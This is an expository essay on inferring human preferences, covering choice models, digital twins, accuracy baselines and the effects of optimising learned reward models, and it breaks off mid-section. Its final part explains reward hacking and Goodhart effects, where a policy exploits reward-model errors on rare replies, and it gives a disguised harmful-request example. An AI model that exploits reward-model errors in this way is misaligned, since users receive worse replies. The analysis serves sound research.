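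Most people would presumably prefer the first clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning here how far the behaviour falls short of the best the robot could have done. The first clip has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because the robot wasted two steps and needs two more to get back to where it started. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) has an example with the same figures, in which two clips both total −2 and one has a regret of 4.

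Knox and colleagues tested both choice models on comparisons made by real people. The regret model fitted the comparisons better and led to better reward functions.

The mathematics shows that if people judge by regret but the modeller assumes that they add up rewards, the fitted reward will be 0 for a step towards the destination and −2 for a step away, although the true reward for every step is −1. The fitted reward is a shaped version of the true one, like the reward in which Tom liked turning left. It will guide the robot correctly until somebody moves the destination, and then it will send the robot to the old one.

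Many researchers still add up rewards because the method is simpler. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the main method for training chatbots on human comparisons can be derived from either choice model. It also explores a different remedy, influencing people so that their comparisons fit the model. That may well produce better training data, but if researchers have taught people to judge clips a certain way, a good fit is no evidence that other people judge them that way.

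### Choosers who are still learning

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves what an observer can infer from the choices of people who are still learning what they like. For example, someone new to a streaming service may watch a western, a comedy and a documentary before discovering that they like thrillers. Most methods would treat the early choices as preferences, or as mistakes by a viewer who already knew what they liked.

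They first consider "no-regret" learners, whose average loss compared with always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. A good way for the observer to identify the favourite is to assume that it is the film the viewer chose last. If each film is worth between 0 and 1, an observer who recommends films this way will lose at most 1 more than the viewer loses while learning.

But the observer cannot generally learn how much the viewer likes anything else. Two viewers might both watch only thrillers from the first day, though one enjoys nothing else and the other enjoys every genre equally. Both count as no-regret learners and leave identical records, so any estimate based on those records must be wrong about at least one of them, however long the records are.

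The observer can do better if the viewer chooses by the logistic rule, using estimates of each genre's value that improve over time. Such a viewer still watches the occasional comedy, and how often this happens shows how comedies compare with thrillers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error can then shrink towards zero, although the observer has to know b and the guarantee is weaker for genres the viewer rarely picks. A viewer who settles quickly on a favourite therefore reveals less than one who keeps making mistakes, provided that the mistakes follow the assumed rule.

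### Criteria that do not simply add up

Many preference models score an option by adding weighted criteria, as the car model did with price, size and fuel economy. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) tested what happens when an evaluator combines criteria differently. Their simulated evaluators saw two criteria, each scored from 1 to 5, and gave an overall rating with some random error. Some evaluators added the weighted scores, others counted only the lower weighted score (a "Leontief" rule), and a third group multiplied the scores together.

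Kitch and Shah compared linear regression with a method that assumes only that a better score on one criterion never lowers the overall rating. They ran 50 trials at each of ten sample sizes, from 50 to 1,000 ratings. When the evaluators added up the criteria, the two methods performed about equally well. For Leontief evaluators, the linear model's error was about 1.2 times the other method's with 50 ratings and more than 13 times with 1,000. The linear model stopped improving at around 400 ratings because more data could only help it find the best weighted sum, and no weighted sum correctly describes how Leontief evaluators rate.

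A linear model can even be wrong about which criterion matters more. Suppose a guest rates a hotel 1 if it is both clean and quiet, and 0 otherwise. The guest has stayed in 10 hotels that were clean and quiet, 40 that were clean but noisy, and 10 that were quiet but dirty. The best-fitting weighted sum gives cleanliness a weight of 0.11 and quiet a weight of 0.44. The guest treats the two alike, but quiet appears four times as important because 40 of the clean hotels were rated 0, compared with 10 of the quiet ones. Kitch and Shah prove that uneven samples can create a false difference in importance, as here, and can also reverse a real one.

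Kitch and Shah then compared the methods on real hotel reviews from Tripadvisor, including 332,349 from 2019, in which guests rated six criteria as well as their stay overall. Across four sets of reviews, the more flexible method reduced the error in predicting overall ratings by 8 to 12 per cent. Much of the remaining error was noise that no such method could remove. After they subtracted an estimate of that noise, the reduction was 54 to 69 per cent. So two models with similar predictive accuracy may differ much more in how well they capture what guests care about. The larger reduction is less certain, because the guests' true preferences are unknown and the noise was estimated from the same reviews used for testing.

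### Language models as choosers

Researchers can tell a language model what to care about, but they do not write the rule it uses to choose. A language model is therefore a harder test than a simulated chooser, and a less clear one. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three language models written personas that described how much to care about their own earnings, a partner's earnings, inequality and the environment. The personas corresponded to 23 sets of intended weights on these four concerns.

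The models played three games against partners whose rule the researchers disclosed. In one, players contributed to a public good, in another they tried to prevent a shared loss, and in the third they drew on a resource that could run out. The researchers selected 500 scenarios for each game. They inferred from the models' choices the preference weights together with several kinds of imperfect decision-making, such as short-sighted planning, repeating the last action and occasional random choices.

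The inferred weights correlated fairly closely with the personas' intended weights, at 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and 0.83 in a separate set of 15 choice tasks. The method identified extreme preferences better than it measured intermediate ones. In the games, the average estimated weight on money was 0.47 for personas meant to give it one third and 0.48 for those meant to give it one half. For a persona meant to care only about the environment, a weight of 1, the average estimates were 0.88, 0.99 and 0.42 in the three games.

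The low figure has several possible explanations. The models may have followed the persona less faithfully in the resource game, or the game may have separated the motives poorly, since a selfish player also has reasons not to exhaust the resource. The assumed choice model could also be wrong. An instruction is a less reliable guide to the true preferences than a planted utility, because a language model can fail to adopt it. Abels and colleagues also acknowledge that inferring preferences and errors together does not show there is only one way to separate them, which is the same problem as with Leo's planners and rewards.

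Still, the inferred weights predicted new choices better than the intended ones did, even with the decision errors refitted. Models fitted in one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as a perfect planner with the intended weights. The separate choice tasks were a poorer guide to choices in the games. Without a persona, all three language models appeared to value a partner's earnings about as much as their own in those tasks, but gave the partner's earnings almost no weight in the games.

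Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found an even wider gap between tasks. They asked seven language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people or animals, and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. Held-out accuracy averaged 0.944 and was never below 0.889. They did not plant preferences in the models, so they tested whether the fitted utilities would predict a different kind of behaviour.

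Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. It was told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. For every comparison, the model wrote one entry for an outcome it had ranked highly and another for one it had ranked low. A panel of three language models judged the entries without seeing which outcome each would fund.

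Across 8,400 pairs, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage, and larger gaps in utility did not raise the win rate. The models could write better, since explicitly asking them to try hard improved quality in 25 of the 28 combinations. They also took some account of consequences, since entries written for harmful causes won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries with no cause attached.

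Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices between outcomes are not evidence that those outcomes motivate a model. A behaviourist might answer that the utilities described the choices correctly and were never a measure of effort. Either way, anyone who used them to predict how hard a model would work would have been wrong, despite the 94 per cent accuracy. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models because of the cost.

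Both studies are about language models, and neither shows that people aren't motivated by the preferences they state. Abels and colleagues point out that researchers trust the choice tasks for humans because people's scores are reliable and predict what they do when money is at stake. But the lesson of the preference reversals applies to people too. A model can be accurate on one kind of question and wrong about another kind of behaviour. The persona results also suggest that a digital twin may capture someone's broad priorities and still get the balance between them wrong.

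### Certifying a reward with a few questions

An AI's learned reward function might be right even if nobody can inspect it. Brown and colleagues, in *Value Alignment Verification* (2020), ask how a person could test it with as few questions as possible. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) describes this kind of test as a driver's test for AI systems.

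Suppose a robot that carries coffee cares about two things, time and spills. Its owner would accept a detour of one or two minutes to avoid a spill, but not one of five or eight. Two questions are enough to check the robot's choices on all four detours. If it would take the two-minute detour, a spill matters more to it than two minutes, so it will also take the one-minute detour. If it would refuse the five-minute detour, it will also refuse the eight-minute one. A robot that answers both questions correctly will therefore make the owner's choice in all four cases, even if it would trade three minutes to avoid a spill and the owner would trade four.

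The inference works because both parties score outcomes by a weighted sum of the same features. Brown and colleagues call this their biggest assumption. If the owner also cares about not waking a baby but the robot has no feature for that, the robot can pass the test and still wake the baby. The test would also be unreliable for someone with Leontief preferences, because one trade-off would no longer determine the others. Brown and colleagues argue that a test based on imperfect features can still be a useful approximation.

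Brown and colleagues also assume that the robot is rational, so that its answers reflect the reward it will act on. The process is easiest for owners who know their own weights and can write them down. Other owners have to compare examples, which a program uses to construct an approximate test. The certificate is then only as reliable as those comparisons. Maria might answer differently in front of her doctor than in front of her colleagues, so the test could certify two systems with opposite goals for her. Brown and colleagues left a full study with human users to future work.

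### Predicting in many kinds of situation

Outside a simulation, the true preferences aren't known, so a model can't be checked against them directly. Steinhardt proposes judging an inferred quantity by whether it supports good predictions in a wide variety of situations, including ones where someone has deliberately changed the conditions. For example, a model of drink purchases that ignores the weather could fit a summer's sales very well by exaggerating how much people like cold drinks, but it would then predict too many sales in winter.

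This is a much stricter standard than ordinary held-out accuracy. The model in which someone enjoys boring tasks is right for 99 days, but it also predicts that the person will carry on after reaching the goal. Zhou and Ackerman's utilities fail when the task changes from choosing to writing, while those of Abels and colleagues do fairly well when the game changes. The standard is hard to apply because, as Steinhardt acknowledges, modellers rarely observe what would have happened in other situations. It also could not distinguish between the explanations of Leo that agree in every possible situation.

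Simulations make it easy to test a method against known preferences. If a method cannot recover the wishes of a simulated procrastinator, whose every motive the researcher wrote down, there is little reason to trust it with a real one. Success is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the method works if people behave like the simulation.

Most of these simulations assume a fixed utility function. A researcher could instead simulate Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. If cake is at the front seven days in ten, the logistic rule will give it the same advantage over fruit that crisps had. The researcher knows this is wrong because they wrote Joe with no preference between the two. A cafeteria manager who gets the same figure from real customers cannot tell from the simulation whether they prefer cake or just take what is at the front, but could find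 out by moving the fruit to the front.

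## Predicting what a particular person will choose

Researchers can't directly observe what a person wants, but they can test whether a model predicts that person's choices. They usually measure its accuracy on held-out choices, which are ones the model wasn't trained on. This accuracy means little unless we also know how well someone could predict the choices without any information about the person, and how often the person gives the same answer when asked again.

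### The baseline and the ceiling

Suppose a survey asks questions with two possible answers, and on every question 70 per cent of people pick the same one. The baseline is then 70 per cent, the accuracy of a program that always predicts the popular answer and uses no information about individuals. When people retake the survey two weeks later, they give the same answers 85 per cent of the time. This test-retest reliability serves as a ceiling, since it seems unfair to expect a model to reproduce people's answers better than they do themselves.

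Suppose a model scores 75 per cent. Dividing 75 by 85 gives 88 per cent, so the model is 88 per cent as accurate as people are at repeating themselves, but the baseline would get 82 per cent on the same measure. The model has gained only 5 of the 15 points it could have gained over the baseline, or a third. That third, rather than the 88 per cent, measures how much the model has learned about individuals. The same two comparisons matter for programs that predict patients' treatment choices, and for reward models that predict which chatbot answer someone will prefer.

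The ceiling is only approximate, because a model can predict a person's choice better than their own earlier choice does. Someone who takes crisps 7 times in 10 will make the same choice on two occasions just 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), yet a model that always predicts crisps will be right 70 per cent of the time. The earlier choice may have been a slip, which a good model won't copy. In the survey, suppose everyone has a usual answer to each question and departs from it at random, at the same rate. If they repeat themselves 85 per cent of the time, they must give their usual answer about 92 per cent of the time. A perfect model would then score 92 per cent, and the model that scores 75 would have closed less than a quarter of the gap. The ceiling may also be too high, because people who remember their first answer may repeat it and look more settled than they are.

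### Completeness and restrictiveness

An accuracy of 55 per cent would be remarkable for someone using past returns to predict whether a stock will rise, and terrible for an astronomer predicting the movement of the Earth. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, use this contrast to argue for judging a theory against the best prediction anyone could achieve. They define

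completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

In the survey example the three error rates are 30, 25 and 15 per cent, so the model's completeness is 5/15, or one third, as before.

The lowest achievable error depends on what the predictor can see. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate it with a lookup table that gives the best prediction for each combination of features in a large data set. They tested how well cumulative prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses and give probabilities the wrong weight, predicts the guaranteed sum people would consider as good as a given lottery. The theory was 95 per cent complete. Their best model of the errors people make when they try to imitate a random sequence was only 24 per cent complete.

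A theory that is 95 per cent complete in this sense may still predict a particular person poorly. The features in the lottery task are the prizes and the odds, so even the lookup table's best prediction is the average valuation of each lottery. A theory that got every average right would be 100 per cent complete, yet it would predict the same number for a cautious person and a gambler. In a study of individuals, those averages would be the baseline.

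A theory can also be nearly complete because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) checks for this by generating random sets of valuations that meet a few basic conditions, such as people preferring more money to less. The theory is fitted to each set, and its remaining error is divided by the error of a naive rule. The average of these ratios is the theory's restrictiveness. It is close to 0 if the theory can fit nearly any data, and close to 1 if it does little better than the naive rule on the generated data.

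Cumulative prospect theory was not very restrictive. With only three adjustable numbers, it also fitted the invented valuations quite well, so its fit to the real ones is less impressive than it looks. A version with the two numbers that govern how people weigh probabilities fitted the real data almost as well and was substantially more restrictive. Bronars's random shoppers similarly showed how easily behaviour with no preferences behind it could pass consistency tests.

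Testing on held-out data does not remove this worry. It protects against a model that has memorised its training data, but Fudenberg and colleagues note that it tends to favour more flexible models as the amount of data grows. One way to limit this flexibility is to specify in advance how likely each value of a theory's adjustable numbers is. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) extends completeness to theories specified this way, which can make predictions without any training data.

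### Twins made from interviews

Most digital twins also predict answers they weren't trained on, since the language model only reads about the person. In the best-known test, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. A language model then read each transcript and predicted that person's answers to 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

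The twins gave the same answer as their human counterparts 68.85 per cent of the time. Two weeks later, the participants repeated their own answers 81.25 per cent of the time. The claim that twins are "85 per cent as accurate" as people comes from dividing the first figure by the second. Twins given only a person's age, gender, race and politics scored 71 per cent on the same measure.

In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues used a newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5, and removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled the interview questions. They also reported a baseline, the accuracy of always predicting the most common answer. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from their figures and the participants' retest score of 79.5 per cent.

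| Prediction based on | Answers matched | Divided by retest score | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twin with demographics only | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |

The demographic twins score respectably in the third column, but they captured almost nothing specific to the individual, while the richer twins captured a good deal. Park and colleagues confirmed this by comparing both kinds with a generic simulation that had no information about the person. The demographic twins matched the generic simulation 75 per cent of the time and the actual person 61 per cent of the time. Twins with interviews and survey answers matched the simulation 64 per cent of the time and the person 73 per cent of the time.

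Some of this accuracy has little to do with preferences. The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and enough information to infer the answer to about four in ten. For example, if a woman mentions that she is a full-time student, the model can infer that she probably has no supervisor at work. That prediction can be correct even if the model knows nothing about what she wants.

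The twins did much worse when money was at stake. The participants played five games in which they made decisions such as how much to share with another player or how far to trust one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the most detailed twins' predictions had an average error of 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and the participants' own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how people act on them when money or reputation is involved. Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, though they designed the study and collected the data before that.

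### The same twins with new questions

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset for such tests. They asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and other topics over four rounds, and repeated 88 of the questions in the last round. Twins built from the answers were about 72 per cent accurate on questions they had not seen, which was 88 per cent of the accuracy with which people repeated their own answers. This seemed to confirm the interview study.

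*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies for which several of the same researchers invited the participants back. They registered their plans in advance. The studies involved 1,784 people and 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share an article or apply for a particular job. The researchers scored each twin by how close its answer came to the person's. If a person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answered 6, the twin was off by a sixth of the scale and scored 0.833.

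The full twins had an average accuracy of 0.748. Twins given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a difference that could easily be chance. The base language model, given no information about the person, scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The 2026 *Science Advances* version describes the twins as "only modestly more accurate" than the base language model. This refers to the lead of 0.014, so it is compatible with the finding that the full twins were no more accurate than the demographic ones.

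The full twins had a clearer advantage in correlation, which measures whether people who gave higher answers to a question had twins that did too. It averaged 0.197 for the full twins and 0.145 for the demographic ones, out of a maximum of 1. Peng and colleagues show with an example how correlation can improve while accuracy doesn't. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives as 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins answer 3 for both, while full twins answer 3 and 5. Every twin is one point out, but the full twins put the two people in the right order. That may be enough for a shop deciding which of two customers should get a wine offer, but an assistant buying wine for one of them needs an accurate estimate of how much that customer likes it.

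An average over many people also hides how much the method's accuracy varies between them. The twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views. To find out whether their own twin is accurate, a person would have to compare its answers with their own.

### What remains after subtracting the average

The two studies used the same people and the same kind of twin but reached nearly opposite conclusions. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) traces the disagreement to how each study scored the twins. If the average support for a policy is 60 out of 100 and nearly everyone is within 15 points of that, a twin that answers 60 for everybody will look accurate. Its correlation on that question will be zero, because it gives the same answer for each person.

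They therefore calculated a baseline that predicts the average of other people's answers to each question. In their reconstruction of Toubia's test, the baseline scored 75.56 per cent and the twins 72.65, while people answering the same questions again scored 81.63. The twins reached 89 per cent of the human score, but the baseline reached almost 93, so the twins closed none of the gap between the baseline and the human score. The baseline also beat the twins in three other datasets, including the 19 new studies.

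A defender of twins might object that this baseline is unfair because it uses other people's answers to the same question. A company with an entirely new product has no such answers, and might value a twin that came close to the average without a survey. Even then, the twin would be useful for guessing what people in general think, rather than what a particular person will choose. Its averages in the new studies could also have replaced only a very small survey, since Peng and colleagues estimate that a sample of about ten people would have been as accurate.

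Ahn and colleagues measured how well the twins predicted individual differences by subtracting the average human answer from both the person's answer and the twin's. If a woman supports the policy at 80 when the average is 60, the test is whether her twin also answers above 60. Some of her 20-point difference may come from a passing mood, but the repeated questions in *Twin-2K-500* show how much of such differences lasts. The lasting part made up 61.2 per cent of the variation, which is the most any model could explain, and the twins explained 5.28 per cent.

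Only a small part of the stable differences between people came from a tendency to answer high or low on everything. Most were specific to the question, as when somebody likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander. The participants' own earlier answers recovered 58 per cent of these question-specific differences, and the twins recovered about 10 per cent. Human inconsistency therefore does not fully explain the twins' errors, because most of what they missed was stable.

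The twins' predictions did, however, contain some information specific to each person. When Ahn and colleagues matched each participant in the new studies with somebody else's predictions, the share of variation explained fell from 4.44 per cent to almost nothing. The records behind the twins also contained more information than the twins used. An ordinary regression on the *Twin-2K-500* records explained 15.35 per cent of the variation, though it had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to each question.

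### Why some twins do better than others

The interview twins beat their baseline comfortably, while the *Twin-2K-500* twins did not beat theirs at all. The most likely reason is that the interview twins had information about each person that was more relevant to the questions. Within *Twin-2K-500*, the twins captured question-specific differences amounting to 13.4 per cent of the variation on ten questions about people's support for policies, but only 0.4 per cent on 29 others. People's views on those 29 were about as stable, so the twins had about as much to capture. Park's best-informed twins could read a person's answers to the rest of the same survey, which probably made their task easier.

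Results from Germany fit this explanation. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a household panel that had asked each of them hundreds of questions about topics such as work, family and spending. They then tested the twins on 183 panel questions they had held back. The best accuracy was 78.8 per cent and the best correlation was 0.590, achieved with different language models. That correlation is three times the one in the 19 new studies. People's answers about their jobs and households probably reveal more about their other answers on such topics than a personality test reveals about their reaction to a hiring algorithm.

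Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, varied the information given to digital twins, which then filled in a personality questionnaire. Twins with only the most relevant facts about a person did nearly as well as twins with everything, while twins with demographics alone did worse. But even the best-informed twins failed a stricter test of whether each answer is as strong a sign of a trait in twins as in people. More than half the questions differed in this way. If admitting to worry, for example, is a much stronger sign of anxiety in twins, the same score means something different for a twin and for its human counterpart.

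Zhang and Ma also tested twins on 17 tasks from *Twin-2K-500*, many of them classic demonstrations of biased reasoning. Accuracy ranged from 67.8 to 72.0 per cent, depending on the language model, but correlations on individual questions were mostly below 0.30. The twins were often more rational than people are. In one task, people decide whether to accept a vaccine, and roughly 45 per cent typically refuse because harm from acting seems worse to them than harm from doing nothing. Twins based on five of the language models refused 0.2 to 9.4 per cent of the time.

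The twins accepted the vaccine almost regardless of whom they represented. A language model could produce those answers from its own training, without any idea of what a particular person would conclude. If true preferences are the ones people would have on reflection, the twins might still have been right about some of the people who refused the vaccine. But the study did not test this, because it did not give people better information and wait to see what they decided.

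### Centaur

Chatbot training may contribute to this excessive rationality. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected transcripts of experiments with 208,021 people and had language models predict each response. Models trained to be helpful assistants or to reason well predicted the responses slightly worse than the raw models they started from. Adding facts about each participant, such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire results, made practically no difference, perhaps because the transcripts already included the person's other responses and the tasks had little to do with the added facts.

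In 2025, Binz and another large team published Centaur, an attempt to train a language model in the opposite direction. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann, the team further trained a 70-billion-parameter model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur then predicted new participants' choices better than the original model had, and the improvement carried over to new tasks. On tasks in the larger 2026 collection that Centaur had never seen, Binz and colleagues found an average improvement of 0.28 standard deviations, twice the typical loss from training a model to reason.

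Critics of Centaur have asked whether it predicts people because it understands what they are doing, or because it continues patterns in their answers. One test is to remove the task instructions. In one experiment in the collection, people see strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk", and press E if the word exists and R if it doesn't. If a model predicts the key presses equally well without the instructions, it doesn't depend on them, but it might still have inferred the task from the earlier presses, as a person watching the participant could. A more informative test replaces the instructions with something like "always press E". A model that uses the instructions should then predict E every time. If the model still predicts R for "bunkpunk", it must be relying on the pattern in the earlier presses.

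The answer matters for predicting preferences because a model can often learn what is at stake only from the instructions. Suppose a participant has picked the left-hand box nine times because it held the larger prize, and the experimenter then announces that the prizes have been swapped. Two models could fit those nine choices equally well and still make different predictions about the next one. A model that has learned from the pattern of choices will predict left again, while a model that has connected the choices with the prize will predict right.

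Centaur also made digital twins worse when Peng and colleagues used it in place of GPT. They suggest several possible reasons, including Centaur's older underlying language model and the way they formatted the questions. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model which predicts people well in experiments will also predict how one person differs from the next.

### What accuracy says about wanting

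Held-out accuracy directly supports only the first of the three meanings of "the AI knows what you want", that the system predicts your choices. That support covers only the kind of question in the test, as the interview twins' results showed when the test changed from survey answers to games with money. A score that doesn't beat the baseline gives no reason to think the system knows anything about you in particular.

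A digital twin could correctly predict that a person will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, but no utility function can rank the options that way. Accurate prediction therefore does not show that a utility function describes the person's choices.

Accuracy is even weaker evidence that a utility function is the person's own. The supermarket's model of Maria could reach the ceiling in predicting her purchases, and the insurer's twin could reach it in predicting her answers, yet the two could still imply different things about whether she wants to smoke. A high ceiling doesn't help either, because the woman with the false belief about the fruit will choose crisps on every retest.

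Telling her the truth would be a better test if the modeller first records predictions of what she will believe about the fruit and what she will choose. Recording both helps the modeller distinguish a mistake about her beliefs from one about her tastes.

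## What happens when a learned utility is optimised

A preference model that predicts a person's choices accurately can still choose badly for them. A held-out test averages over the options people ordinarily face, so a large error on a rare option hardly affects the result. A system that acts for someone looks for the option with the highest predicted utility. That option may rank first because the person would love it, or because the model overestimates its utility.

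Suppose a viewer would enjoy each of 100 films equally, at 5 out of 10, and a model's estimates are each off by a random amount of up to 1 point in either direction. The estimates are right on average, but the highest will probably be close to 6, so a service that recommends that film will overestimate how much the viewer will enjoy it. The viewer loses nothing here because the films are equally good, but would lose out if the model overrated a bad film and the service recommended it over a better one.

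### One bad reply in a thousand

Suppose a reward model scores a chatbot's replies correctly, except that it gives the highest score to the kind users find worst. The chatbot writes a reply of this kind once in every 1,000 attempts. If a tester draws pairs of replies at random, only about 0.2 per cent will include one, so the reward model will rank at least 99.8 per cent of pairs correctly.

A chatbot that sends the first reply it writes will send a bad one 0.1 per cent of the time. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n replies and sends the one with the highest score. A bad reply gets the highest score, so the chatbot sends one whenever it is among the n. The probability of this is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 1.6 per cent for 16 replies, 9.5 per cent for 100, and 63 per cent for 1,000. Users get more bad replies as n grows, even though the reward model's accuracy stays the same.

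Choosing by score can also help before it harms. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible replies. Two have a probability of 49 per cent each, with true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2 per cent and a true quality of 0.4. The reward model weights quality at 60 per cent and an irrelevant feature at 40 per cent. The third reply has so much of this feature that it scores 0.64, against 0.62 and 0.48 for the others. The table shows the results of best-of-n sampling with these figures.

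| Replies drawn | Average score of the reply sent | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The score keeps rising with extra draws. At first they mostly replace the mediocre common reply with the good one, but later they mostly replace the good one with the rare bad one.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the effect in reward models, using a stronger reward model to stand in for people's true preferences. They found that optimising against the weaker model could eventually make replies worse, both in best-of-n sampling and in reinforcement learning, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports the same pattern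 across a wide range of simulated environments and proposes stopping optimisation early. In the three-reply example, a developer should stop at about four draws, but can't tell this from the score and needs other information about quality, or about how wrong the score could be.

Optimising an imperfect reward model does not always lower quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a model that overrates every reply by the same amount, which does no harm. It also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues showing that quality can also improve steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

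Optimisation also helps a critic look for mistakes efficiently. In the first example, a tester who showed users random pairs of replies would need about 500 pairs, on average, to find one bad reply. A tester who had the chatbot write 1,000 replies and showed a user only the highest-scoring one would find a bad reply 63 per cent of the time. If the user prefers an ordinary reply that scored lower, the reward model has ranked that pair wrongly. The optimiser can't be at fault, because it did find a high-scoring reply.

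### How small an error is small enough

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves two results relating a reward model's average error to the harm it can do. The paper averages the error over the model's training data and divides it by the range between the highest and lowest true rewards. It measures harm by regret, which is 0 if the optimised system does as well as possible by the true reward and 1 if it does as badly as possible.

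The first result is that a small enough average error in the reward model guarantees low regret, provided the data include every option at least occasionally. The reason is easy to see when there is only one decision to make. A system will pick an option that is half the range worse than the best one only if the reward model overrates the bad option, underrates the best one, or both, by at least half the range in total. If every option makes up at least one thousandth of the data, errors that large add at least 0.05 per cent of the range to the average error. An average error below 0.05 per cent therefore guarantees a regret below half the range.

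When a system makes a series of decisions, the guarantee holds if the average error e satisfies

e < ((1 − g) / √2) × (range of J / range of R) × d × L

Here L is the regret to be avoided, g is the discount factor, and d is the share of the data made up by the rarest combination of situation and action. The range of R is the gap between the highest and lowest true rewards, and the range of J is the gap between the best and worst totals that any policy can achieve. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri (2025) says that this bound is tight up to a factor of √2, so a better proof could not relax it much. A chatbot can write so many different replies that the rarest are almost absent from any data set, which makes d tiny and the permitted error too small to achieve in practice.

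The second result starts from a fixed limit on the error. Suppose a developer accepts any reward model with an average error below 1 per cent. The model that overrates one reply in 1,000 passes, because an error of roughly the whole range on that reply adds only about 0.1 per cent to the average. A system that always sends the kind of reply the model scores highest then has a regret of 1. In general, if some bad behaviour makes up a smaller share of the data than the permitted error, a reward model can pass the test and still rank that behaviour first.

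Collecting better data may not solve this. If there are more than 100 entirely different ways to behave badly, at least one must make up less than 1 per cent of any data set, so no data set is safe at that tolerance. Fluri gives the example of a chatbot asked how to build a bomb. The training data may teach the reward model to penalise harmful answers in ordinary English, but the data will contain hardly any in which a cat emoji replaces every space.

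Developers usually add a penalty, called regularisation, for moving too far from the original chatbot's behaviour. The best policy then multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(score/k), where k is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If all the other replies have equal scores, a reply that started at 1 in 1,000 will make up half of the output only if its score is about 6.9 × k higher than theirs. A strong penalty can therefore make a moderate scoring error harmless, but it also holds back rare, excellent replies.

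Fluri and colleagues prove that, with enough accuracy, regularised training will reduce the chatbot's regret, unless the original chatbot was already the best policy once the penalty is counted. They also prove that for any fixed penalty and error, some bad replies can be rare enough to cause high regret. A reply that started at 1 in a million has to score 13.8k above the others to take over half of the output. That is twice as much overrating as before, but on a thousandth as much data, so it adds 1/500 as much to the average error. People usually compare replies from the original chatbot, so they are least likely to see the rare replies that most need checking.

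These worst-case results show that a harmful reward model could pass the test, but not how likely training is to produce one. Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason why it might. The paper analyses policy gradient methods, the usual way of training language models by reinforcement learning, in which a reply's influence on training depends on how likely the language model currently is to produce it. In the paper's simplified setting, if the reward model's only errors are on very improbable replies, they hardly affect a training run of limited length.

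Shang and colleagues also prove that some errors in a reward model can help training. If a mediocre reply is much more common than the best one, training can get stuck on it for a long time, so a reward model that wrongly gives it a low score may get the chatbot to the best reply sooner. The damage from an error therefore depends on the optimisation method as well as the error's size. For example, best-of-1,000 sampling will often find a reply that a short training run would never reach.

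### Whether benchmark scores predict the result

Developers commonly judge a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of paired replies with the better one in each pair marked. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether this accuracy predicts what happens after optimisation. They trained ten reward models on versions of the same data with different shares of the labels reversed. They then used each model in turn as the source of "true" preferences and treated the other nine as learned models, which gave 90 pairings of a "true" model with a learned one.

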